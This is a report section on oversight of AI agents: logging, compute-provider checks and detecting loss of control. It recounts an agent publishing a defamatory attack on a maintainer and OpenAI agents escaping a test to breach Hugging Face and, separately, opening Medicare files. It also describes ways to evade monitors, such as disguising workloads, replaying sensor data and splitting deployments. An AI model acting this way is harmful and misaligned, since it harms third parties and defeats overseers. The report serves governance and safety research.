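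Even a perfect local monitor can't detect or stop some problems. Chan and colleagues describe agents that rapidly move data or money between organisations. One agent doing this may be harmless, but a vast number doing it at once could overload servers or contribute to a stock market crash. A deployer that runs many of those agents can see the common pattern and pause them. A home operator sees only one agent behaving normally, and no one can pause all the others.

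### Logs stay with the operator

Agent software often keeps records without the operator setting this up. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway logging*, the Gateway writes messages to the terminal and to log files with one structured record per line. When it starts, it records the default model for new sessions. It also keeps transcripts of the agent's sessions in separate files.

The operator controls how much of this record survives. By default, OpenClaw deletes the Gateway's dated log files after 24 hours. Someone who investigates a few days after a failure may therefore find no trace of it in those files, although the session transcripts may still exist. The operator can also move the log file and choose how detailed it is, from "trace" to "silent" in OpenClaw's documentation.

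By default, OpenClaw removes sensitive tokens, such as access keys, from its logs and transcripts, which protects the operator if somebody steals the files. The software recognises secrets by their patterns, so it can miss an ordinary password in the middle of a sentence. Operators can add their own patterns or turn the feature off, so two people using the same agent software may have different records of the same task.

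Other software has different defaults. Docker, for example, offers isolated environments, called sandboxes, for running agents. According to Docker's *Local audit logs*, its software never deletes completed audit files and leaves the operator to decide how long to keep them. It completes a file after five minutes, 1,000 events or 50 megabytes, whichever comes first, or when the software shuts down normally. Until then the file is provisional, so a crash could leave an incomplete record of the last few minutes, which an investigator would probably most want to see.

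Agent records also lack a common format. *OpenClaw Observability, Traceability, and Local Agent Logging* (2026), one person's inspection of three programs, found that OpenClaw used a mixture of logs, a database and readable workspace files, Codex relied more on internal state, and Claude Code organised its records as transcripts for each project. This evidence is limited and software changes quickly, but anyone comparing agents across operators will probably have to convert the records first. An operator who moves an agent's memory from one program to another faces the same problem.

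All these records are ordinary files that the operator can edit or delete. The agent may be able to do so too, because, as *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) observes, OpenClaw typically runs with the same privileges as the person who installed it. A deployer can also alter its logs, but it is a separate party from the user whose conduct may be in question. If a self-run agent uses a hosted model, an investigator could compare the operator's log with any records the model company has kept, but this is impossible with a local model.

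An honest operator has some reason to keep logs, mainly to find out why the agent failed, but may still delete them to save space or keep family members' messages private. An operator whose agent has harmed someone else has a stronger reason to delete them, unless the law requires keeping them.

### The loss of pooled data

Even if every operator kept a perfect log, dividing the records among them would hide rare failures. Suppose an agent makes a particular mistake, such as paying the same invoice twice, once in every 10,000 runs. A deployer with 1,000,000 runs would expect 100 cases, and by comparing them it might discover that they all involve invoices with two dates.

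Now suppose that 20,000 operators each run the agent 50 times. Together they also make 1,000,000 runs and can expect 100 double payments. An operator's chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure in one run and n is the number of runs. With p = 0.0001 and n = 50, this is about 0.5%. About 100 operators see one double payment each, and the other 19,900 see none. The chance that at least one operator sees two is roughly one in five.

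| Runs by one party | Expected failures | Chance of seeing at least one | Chance of seeing at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost certain | Almost certain |

An operator who sees a double payment can learn little from it. With one failure in 50 runs, they would estimate a rate of 2%, which is 200 times the true rate, while everyone else would estimate zero from their own records. The affected operator may reasonably blame the invoice, get the money back and forget about it.

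Changes in the failure rate are even harder for a single operator to notice. If an update doubles the rate, a deployer's expected count rises from 100 to 200 failures per million runs. A count of 100 usually varies by only about 10 by chance, so the increase is obvious. For an operator with 50 runs, the chance of seeing a failure rises from 0.5% to 1%, so the operator will probably see none before or after the update.

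This calculation assumes that every run is equally likely to fail and that failures are independent, but real failures often cluster. If the agent makes the mistake only with one supplier's invoices, that supplier's customers may see it repeatedly while others never do. This can help the affected operators notice the problem, but they still cannot tell how many others have it.

The deployer's advantage also depends on recognising failures and keeping enough data to compare them. A company that runs a million tasks under a no-retention contract may learn less than the table suggests. Some data can still be pooled when deployment is decentralised, for instance when thousands of operators use the same hosted model. Operators could also share their results. If 5% of the 20,000 operators did so, their 50,000 runs would contain about five double payments, enough to show that the problem exists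 but too few to measure its frequency precisely. Those who volunteered might also be more careful than most operators.

### Why a developer cannot recall downloaded weights

A deployer that finds the cause of a failure can fix it for all customers, because its servers determine which version of a model answers them. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After the release, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

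OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. This figure gives some idea of how widely the copies have spread, but it is not a count of users, since one person or automated program may download the model many times.

A downloaded model can run without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot replace it remotely. The developer can remove the official download or publish a corrected version, but existing copies still work, people can pass them on, and the developer may not know whom to warn.

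A correction works only if people choose to install it, as Tse and colleagues point out. Installing it can take a lot of work. A clinic that has fine-tuned a flawed model on its own documents would have to repeat the training with the corrected version and test the result. A flaw in a shared base model can persist in every application whose developers don't install the correction.

Agent software is somewhat easier to repair. OpenClaw's daily update check lets its developers tell operators about a new version. An updated program might also compensate for a flaw in the model, for example by requiring approval before a second payment of the same amount. But operators can switch off the check or ignore its notices.

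A developer can gain some experience with a model before releasing its weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. While people use a model through the developer's API, the developer can watch for unexpected behaviour and withdraw the model if necessary. It can do neither with copies that people later download, including when they use them in ways that nobody tried during the trial period.

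### What developers can still learn

Tse and colleagues propose several indirect ways to monitor models after release. One is for developers to study misuse of comparable hosted models, on the assumption that people attempt similar things with downloaded ones. If criminals use a hosted model to write fraudulent invoices, developers of open models have reason to test for that. But people who know a company is watching may behave differently, and those with the most to hide may avoid hosted models. This method can suggest kinds of misuse, but not how often they occur on private machines.

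Developers can also examine altered models that people publish on sites such as Hugging Face. A sudden increase in versions without safety training would be a useful warning. Developers could use a version's parameters to infer which original model it came from, but Casper and colleagues explain that with current methods, mapping a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. Models that have several parents or learned from another model's outputs are difficult to trace, and people can deliberately obscure a model's origin. Public files also don't show what private versions exist or what people do with a model after downloading it.

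Tse and colleagues also recommend shared systems for early warning and incident response. These could bring together some of the scattered cases in the double-payment example, but only if operators notice the second payment, suspect the agent and report it.

Z.AI acknowledges in its framework that these techniques do not close the visibility gap and that methods for monitoring released open-weight models are underdeveloped. The admission is more credible because Z.AI publishes such models and has no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

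### Operators who keep good records

Many operators, especially firms, have good reasons to monitor their own agents. A firm whose agent pays an invoice twice loses its own money, and its managers will want to know why. The firm's records may also be better than a deployer's. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its sample of tool calls took place, whereas a firm that runs a trading agent can check its accounts.

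Firms do not always take advantage of this. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested the security of two proprietary agent systems and found that logs did not always include the agents' reasoning, action and result at each step. Conventional logs recorded how an agent interacted with the computer system around it, which is less useful for understanding why it misbehaved. Two systems are a small sample, and Eykholt and colleagues mention several projects that were already developing better logging for agents.

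A self-run agent may be easier to record than a large commercial one. Eykholt and colleagues note that commercial agents can span many machines and services, while open-source projects often keep everything on one machine. Most programming tools with a built-in AI assistant also keep logs locally. A competent operator of such an agent could have a complete record of what it did.

For these operators, the remaining problem is outsiders' access to the records. In the earlier example, a firm with 100,000 runs would expect about ten double payments, enough to find the cause and correct its own agent. Competitors using the same model might be making the same mistake, but the firm has no particular reason to tell them, and its logs may contain confidential information. A regulator would first have to learn that the firm uses agents, then obtain the records and decide whether to trust them. A supplier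 that is paid twice may not know that an agent was involved.

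## What investigators could learn from incidents with and without central logs

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on an engineer named Scott Shambaugh, who had to investigate without the operator's logs. Five months later Hugging Face investigated an intrusion by agents that turned out to belong to OpenAI, which had its own records.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

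Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. The project's code is on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. In the second week of February, an account named crabby-rathbun opened one. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, the pull request offered a minor potential improvement in speed, and the account's profile was full of crustacean emoji, a hint that its owner used OpenClaw.

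Shambaugh closed the request. His blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives two reasons: Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new code contributions, and he had written up this task as practice for beginners.

The agent replied on GitHub with a link to a post on its own blog, dated 11 February. In its comment, which Willison reproduces, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and told him to judge the code instead of the coder. The post was about 1,100 words long and drew on research into Shambaugh, some of which was wrong. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online, and it kept submitting code to other projects.

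Shambaugh realised at once that he was probably dealing with an agent, and he began writing his own account the same day. He told Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he had been lucky because the agent's website identified it as an agent and he knew enough about the technology not to fear that an unhinged person was behind the rant.

### What GitHub's public data showed

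GitHub records the time of each public action, and anyone can collect the data. After Shambaugh asked for help with forensics, Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how, and Shambaugh used the method to collect a fuller dataset. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. This 59-hour period included the pull request, the attack and the apology, with the attack appearing about 8 hours in.

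Few people could work at regular intervals for 59 hours, so the pattern of activity on GitHub is good evidence that software did most of the work. It is much weaker evidence about the attack. Shambaugh told Weiss that the attack took up only one or two of those hours, and that somebody could have been steering the agent for part of the time. If the operator had sent a five-word order in the seventh hour, the pattern could have looked the same.

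Shambaugh also plotted the account's activity by time of day, which can suggest where a person lives. But the agent often responded to other people, so he thought the plot mostly showed when American users were active. The agent's own comments were no more helpful. In one, it wrote that it had only received guidance about arguing with maintainers after the incident, but it also seemed to name itself as the source of that guidance. Shambaugh thought the comment was too confused to be strong evidence.

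### The operator's account

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They wrote that MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent that ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. They had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and schedule its own checks of GitHub. They called this a social experiment and wrote that they had supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words.

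The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They wrote that when the agent reported the negative reaction, they told it only to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that it is still unclear why the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. It contained a line describing the agent as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file too, and the operator could not say when some of the more combative lines were added.

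Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to run the agent to prove it by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, which is fair evidence that its author controlled the agent, but not that the statement was true. As Shambaugh points out, the operator could have made up all of it, including the personality file.

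The fullest record may no longer exist. The operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, leaving the agent's internal structure "unrecoverable", according to a notice on the agent's GitHub profile quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* The operator presumably controlled that profile too, so the deletion is also only the operator's claim, and they may have kept a copy. Shambaugh had asked them to shut the agent down, but they could have done that without deleting anything.

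### Who held which records

The table shows what each party would ordinarily have held, given the set-up the operator described. The agent's blog was also in a public GitHub repository.

| Party | Records it would ordinarily have held | What outsiders obtained |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Times and content of public actions, the blog's files, the account's email address | The public part |
| Model companies | Prompts and outputs for their own calls, if they kept them; account and payment details | Nothing |
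| Server host | Account and payment details; the contents of the disk until the operator deleted them | Nothing |
| Operator | Session transcripts, messages to the agent, earlier versions of SOUL.md | A statement and one version of SOUL.md |

The disk may have held months of private messages and attachments. O'Reilly, a researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed online, said an intruder could copy that much from one of them, "everything the agent has seen" (Krebs on Security, 2026).

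### What the missing records would settle

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are the judgements of one person, who was the target of the attack. He listed the evidence for each possibility but did not calculate the figures from it.

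Most of Shambaugh's evidence concerns whether software wrote the post. The agent researched and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words each faster than a person could have by hand, and the prose had the usual marks of AI writing. The operator's statement had spelling mistakes and used a different kind of apostrophe from the posts. Shambaugh still thought the agent could be a human impostor, partly because an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. A model company's log could settle the question if it contained tool requests that matched the actions on GitHub.

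Much less of the evidence helps to show whether the agent acted alone or followed a short order. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which suggests autonomy because it would be odd behaviour if a troll were directing it. The operator's behaviour suggests direction, since they stayed anonymous, waited six days and gave only a half-hearted apology. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN within two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists. His odds of almost four to one for autonomy over direction therefore depend heavily on how he interprets the operator's behaviour.

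The transcript of the eight hours before the post would show whether the operator had sent an order. A model company's copy would be better evidence than the operator's. According to the operator, they switched between several companies' models, so no single company had the full record. But an investigator might need only the prompt that led to the post, which would normally include any order the operator had just given. The company that received that prompt could look for it by searching its records for Shambaugh's name.

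It would have to do so before deleting them. With 30-day retention, a prompt from 11 February would have been deleted on about 13 March. Shambaugh spoke to Weiss on 9 March, when the operator was still anonymous. He said that tracing them would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address and then another to Google, which would "maybe" lead to a person. The server host or a model company might have the operator's name in its billing records, but an investigator would first have to work out which companies to ask. Shambaugh had found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic, but he kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

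It is also unclear who wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md. Spelling mistakes in some of them suggest a human, while others read like a model's work. OpenClaw puts the file into its prompts, so a model company that stored those prompts would have dated copies of it. A line might be missing from company A's last prompt on Monday and present in its first on Wednesday. If the agent used company B's model on Tuesday, company A could not tell whether that model added the line or the operator typed it. The file's full edit history could settle the question, and Shambaugh had asked to see it before the operator came forward. If the operator followed OpenClaw's advice to back up the workspace to a private repository, part of that history may have survived the deletion.

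Shambaugh thinks it matters little to the public how autonomous the agent was, because either way personalised harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. It matters more to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. If the operator ordered the harassment, the remedy is to find and deter people like them, but if nobody ordered it, a well-meaning person could cause the same harm with a similar file.

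### How OpenAI's agents came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company had not determined which model was involved or whether it was hosted or open-weight.

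Hugging Face could nonetheless reconstruct much of what the agents had done. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later analysis, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The investigators recovered these from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used, then matched them with logs from Hugging Face's own platform. The agents had encrypted their payloads, but the investigators deciphered most of them using open-weight models. This record is far more detailed than the one Shambaugh could get from GitHub, and it came largely from systems the agents had accessed.

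The link to OpenAI emerged when the two companies compared credentials. Willison (2026) gives the sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it was among the victims. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on Artifactory, a system for storing software packages, connected this with its own cybersecurity tests and began to revoke the affected credentials. Some of these belonged to Hugging Face, so on 20 July OpenAI asked for help revoking them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

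This discovery required both OpenAI's internal investigation and Hugging Face's knowledge of which credentials the intruder had taken. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not rule out that a private operator was running the agents with an open-weight model. In that case, no deployer would have been conducting a parallel investigation, and Hugging Face might have had a record of the same 17,600 actions without knowing who was responsible for them.

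### Late detection and controlled disclosure

OpenAI made the connection a week after the last action that Hugging Face recovered. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) argues that the company's production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is OpenAI's own judgement after the event, but if it is right, the company already had suitable monitoring and was not using it effectively where these agents ran. The report promises better monitoring and alerting for research systems and a more centralised process for responding to incidents.

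Details reached the public slowly, first from the victim, Hugging Face, which published its technical reconstruction on 27 July. Two days later Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted it with OpenAI's much shorter account. OpenAI presented more at a security conference on 5 August and published its 37-page report on 26 August, 37 days after it had made the connection.

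Some of that time probably went into getting the facts right. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published faster but later corrected what it had said about the attack's duration and the datasets. On 30 July it also corrected a claim about whose outside testing system the agents had used. An unknown third party had set up that system, so even an investigation with this much data left one participant unidentified.

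Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. They published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's report. But OpenAI limited their analysis to events between 7 and 13 July, which covers the attack but not the following week, when OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Their analysis therefore cannot be used to check independently how quickly the company recognised the problem or what it did next.

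Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had needed OpenAI's consent. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement, but Arnold and Llerena thought no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, so they want a new one.

In another case, OpenAI took longer to learn what its agent had done. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event and between 10 and 40 days after finding out. A company may reasonably want to establish which files an agent opened before contacting a government, but the owner of the files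 cannot protect anyone affected until it knows they were opened.

### Comparing the three cases

| | MJ Rathbun | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | 11 February | 9–13 July | 18 June |
| When the affected party knew of the incident | The same day | By 16 July | By 10 September |
| When the party running the agents knew what they had done | Soon afterwards, by its own account | 20 July | August |
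| Who was responsible | An anonymous operator | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The target learned of the incident fastest in the case without central logs, because the agent sent him a link to its attack. How quickly an affected party finds out depends largely on the kind of harm, since a public insult is easier to notice than someone reading a file.

Central records made the most difference to attribution. OpenAI could connect the July intrusion to its own tests, and the public now knows which company to hold to account. In Shambaugh's case, the only person known to have the full record chose what to publish and reportedly deleted the rest. If one company had run MJ Rathbun as a service and kept its logs, it could have checked them for an instruction from the user and looked up the account. Somebody would still have had to request this information, and the company would have had to agree or receive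 a court order.

Those records did not guarantee that incidents would be detected or disclosed promptly. A log helps with detection only if a person or automated system examines it in time. Disclosure depends on whoever holds the log. OpenAI had the best evidence and also the most to lose from publishing it, because the agents were its own. Shambaugh had much less data, but he could publish his GitHub dataset for anyone to check without asking the operator's permission.

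Three cases are too few to generalise from. Two involve the same company, and they differ from the MJ Rathbun case in the kind of harm and the investigators' resources. A well-staffed security team might have learned more about MJ Rathbun than Shambaugh could in his spare time. Arnold and Llerena also mention separate incidents in which agents from Meta and Anthropic hacked third parties, and a fair comparison would have to include those. It would still omit incidents that nobody noticed or reported, and if self-run agents are harder to trace, incidents involving them are probably more likely to be missing.

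## What compute providers can see and require

When an operator deletes an agent's logs, the company that rented out the machine may still know who the customer was. Chan and colleagues propose a more active role for such companies. A user who runs a vast number of agents could do far more harm than a user who runs one, but would also use a noticeable amount of computing power. If a provider can identify large deployments and establish that they involve agents, it could ask the customer for proof of visibility measures, such as identifiers or logs.

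This can work only for agents on rented hardware. It also depends on how much the provider can learn about a customer's work.

### What a provider knows without reading the data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses compute providers' privacy policies and interviews with the providers to work out what information they already collect.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can customers falsify it? |
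|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, card details, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Group of linked machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by changing how the work runs, which probably slows it down |
| Single machine | How busy its chips and memory are | Some do | Partly, in the same way |
| The work itself | Code and data | No | Not applicable |

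Suppose a company rents a server to run an open-weight model and 200 agents. The provider knows who is paying, which chips the customer has and for how long. It may also know that the chips are busy all night, but it does not ordinarily see the prompts, tool requests or transcripts.

To see these, a provider would have to copy the memory or disk of the customer's virtual machine. But Heim and colleagues say that providers typically design their services so that they cannot inspect customers' code and data, and confidential computing can prevent a provider from doing so even if it wants to.

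According to Heim and colleagues, a provider without access to a customer's code or data cannot currently verify details such as which model the customer has deployed, so it is hard for the customer to prove anything about its agents. A company with 200 agents could declare that they all keep logs, or send a log from one of them, but the provider could not check the rest. The provider could close the account of a customer who refused to answer, but it could not shut down one model or agent and leave the others running.

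### Identity checks for large customers

Banks must establish who their customers are, a practice known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends that the US government require compute providers to make similar checks. A provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and the identities of the people who ultimately own or control it, and compare these with government registers. It would also ask what the computing power was for, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

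The checks would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim define by the total operations a customer's chips perform. Providers can calculate this from the chip-hours they already bill, without looking at any data. Egan and Heim suggest starting at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million, with warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. Only a handful of models would have reached the threshold in 2023.

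The paper covers oversight of the development of advanced models and explicitly excludes inference. Agents appear in a footnote about a hypothetical AI model that spreads like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing power. Checking that each customer is a legitimate legal entity could prevent this.

Identity checks could also help with more ordinary agents. An investigator who traced an agent to a rented server could get the customer's verified name from the provider, instead of one the customer may have made up. But MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, ran on a single virtual machine and called other companies' models, so its operator would have rented far too little compute to reach a threshold based on GPT-4.

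### US rules on cloud customers

In 2023, American cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI hardware, according to Egan and Heim. The following January, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring them to verify the identity of every foreign person who opens or keeps an account. The requirement would have applied regardless of how much computing the customer used, so it could have covered a foreign operator with one small server. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* also has sections on foreign resellers and on reporting the training of large AI models.

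*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (i2Coalition, 2024), an industry submission, asked the department to lighten providers' duties by letting them rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would be cheaper than investigating, but a customer with something to hide could sign a false certification.

Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains that the proposal implemented two executive orders, one from 2021 on malicious cyber activity and one from 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the proposal's status is uncertain.

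A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is binding, but it serves a different purpose. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence if they have reason to know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An NVIDIA H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres as one.

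Suppliers have to ask who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre will not say, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers and data centres may need to learn about their customers' customers and how they use the capacity. The rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so it can affect even companies that only supply models.

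These checks are meant to establish who controls a customer and where it is headquartered. They could reveal a Chinese company behind an intermediary in Singapore, but a German company could run thousands of agents in the same data centre without having to disclose that it was doing so.

The rule may also change. It is interim and open for comment until 18 January 2027, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises doubts about its legal basis. The bureau that issued it had advised that selling computing capacity did not fall under the export regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its powers.

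### How many agents fit on one server

A server can run roughly N = T / r agents at once, where T is the number of tokens the server can process per second and r is the average number each agent uses per second. A server that processes 5,000 tokens per second could run 5,000 / 25 = 200 agents if each uses 25 tokens per second, or 90,000 tokens an hour.

These inputs are illustrative, but an operator can measure both. The program that serves the model can report its throughput, and r is an agent's total tokens divided by its running time, including time spent waiting for a website or a person. An agent that uses 25 tokens per second while working but waits four-fifths of the time averages 5, so the server could run 1,000 of them.

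| Server throughput (tokens per second) | Agents averaging 5 tokens per second | Agents averaging 25 | Agents averaging 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 200 |

The formula gives an upper limit on the number of agents. The real number may be lower because each active agent's history takes up memory on the chips and their requests can overlap. Still, a provider that knows only the server's total load cannot tell whether 50 agents are using it or 1,000.

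A threshold based on training would miss all of them. If the server costs $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year, a customer running 200 agents on it would take 285 years to spend $50 million. With 50 servers and 10,000 agents, it would take almost six years, and the first warning, at 50%, would come after nearly three. The comparison is rough because Egan and Heim's threshold counts operations rather than dollars, but the gap is so wide that a more exact calculation would hardly affect the conclusion. The November export rule has a lower threshold, but 760 H100 chips would still fill 95 eight-chip servers, enough for 19,000 agents at 200 per server.

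Customers can also divide their work to stay below a threshold. American banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some people responded by splitting their money across accounts or days, which is now a crime. Splitting a training run is inconvenient because developers want thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Agents that work independently don't need these connections, so an operator could put 50 on each of four providers' servers at little extra cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says verifiers should assume a single actor may be coordinating what look like many separate customers.

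Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare their customer lists to find such cases. A technique called private set intersection would let two companies find their shared customers without revealing the others. But antitrust law may restrict this kind of cooperation between competitors, and the comparison would fail if the operator used a different company name with each provider.

### Telling agents from other work

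A provider that notices a busy server still has to find out what the customer uses it for, a task researchers call workload classification. Heim and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished ten types of AI workload with 95% accuracy, using technical data from more than 3,000 jobs. They caution that real data centres are more varied than research ones, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if the provider reports its findings to a regulator.

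That error rate can make most alerts false when the target is rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 workloads are large agent deployments, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of them and 95% of the rest. It would flag 95 of the agent deployments and 495 of the other 9,900 workloads, so about five out of six alerts would be wrong.

This research mostly tries to separate training from inference, and it includes no such classifier for agents. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded its current for five seconds at a time. From 930 recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognisable mainly because it updates the model's parameters, which inference does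 not do.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference. The most successful disguise mixed small updates with real inference. A classifier trained on other disguises but not this one detected it only 48–88% of the time, although an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. They tested a single chip, and the detection method requires physical access to the hardware.

An approach with less overhead uses the chip's own sensors. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari collected sensor readings from 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 that did not involve machine learning. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator controls the software that reads these sensors, and so could replay readings from innocent work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) likewise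 notes that current chips provide little data that an outsider can trust.

Even a perfect version of these methods would not find agents. They are designed to detect secret model training and treat inference as harmless, so someone running agents would not need to disguise the workload. A fraudster's agents, an airline's booking agents and a chatbot would all count as inference. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists as an open question whether providers could use the data they already collect to recognise inference that involves malicious cyber activity.

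Network traffic might help a provider identify agents. Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to communicate little with the internet. Agents, in contrast, often contact many websites, but so do search engine crawlers. And if the agent software runs on the operator's laptop and only the model runs on the rented server, the provider sees the traffic between the two, not the websites that the agent visits.

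### Companies that host or route open-weight models

A company that hosts an open-weight model and charges for each call can recognise agents much more easily than one that rents out bare hardware. It receives the prompts, and a prompt that contains descriptions of tools and the results of earlier tool requests probably comes from an agent. The host also counts each account's tokens to bill for them. It may still be unable to tell how many agents share an account, as Anthropic found with customers of its API.

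Proposals for compute providers can easily overlook companies that offer ready-made models. Heim and colleagues exclude these services from their definition of a compute provider, though they think the same measures could help there. These companies are already deployers in Chan and colleagues' sense, so they could monitor requests and keep logs without any new technique for classifying workloads.

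How much text is kept depends on each company's policy and contracts. A router such as OpenRouter also keeps its own records. OpenRouter's stated policy in 2025 was to keep details such as token counts for every request, but to store prompts and replies only for customers who had opted in. The companies that ran the models had their own policies, so one might keep a prompt that OpenRouter had not. An investigator would first need the router's records to learn which company had handled the request.

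OpenRouter also publishes rankings of models by the number of tokens it processes. These totals can show that a model has become popular, but not who uses it or what their agents do.

### Is inference a reliable detection point?

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about detecting agents from outside. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, they call inference by a small number of cloud companies "the single most reliable structural detection point currently available". They reason that AI systems increasingly gain capability by doing more computation while they work, and that every reasoning step of a highly capable agent must pass through one of these companies. A monitor could therefore watch for unexpected traffic to them.

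This judgement comes from a literature review and 14 expert interviews. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their methods on a real loss of control, because there has been no confirmed case. They rate the feasibility of monitoring this traffic as only medium, and rate collecting user-published transcripts of worrying AI behaviour higher.

An agent whose model runs on local hardware is the clearest exception, because it sends no inference traffic to a cloud company. Bollinger and colleagues concede that outsiders can observe less as agents move from the cloud to hybrid and then fully local setups. Their claim concerns the most capable agents, so its value depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes inference as more distributed than training and moderately portable, because companies can run copies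 of a model in several locations. An organisation that can afford suitable servers could run a large open-weight model itself.

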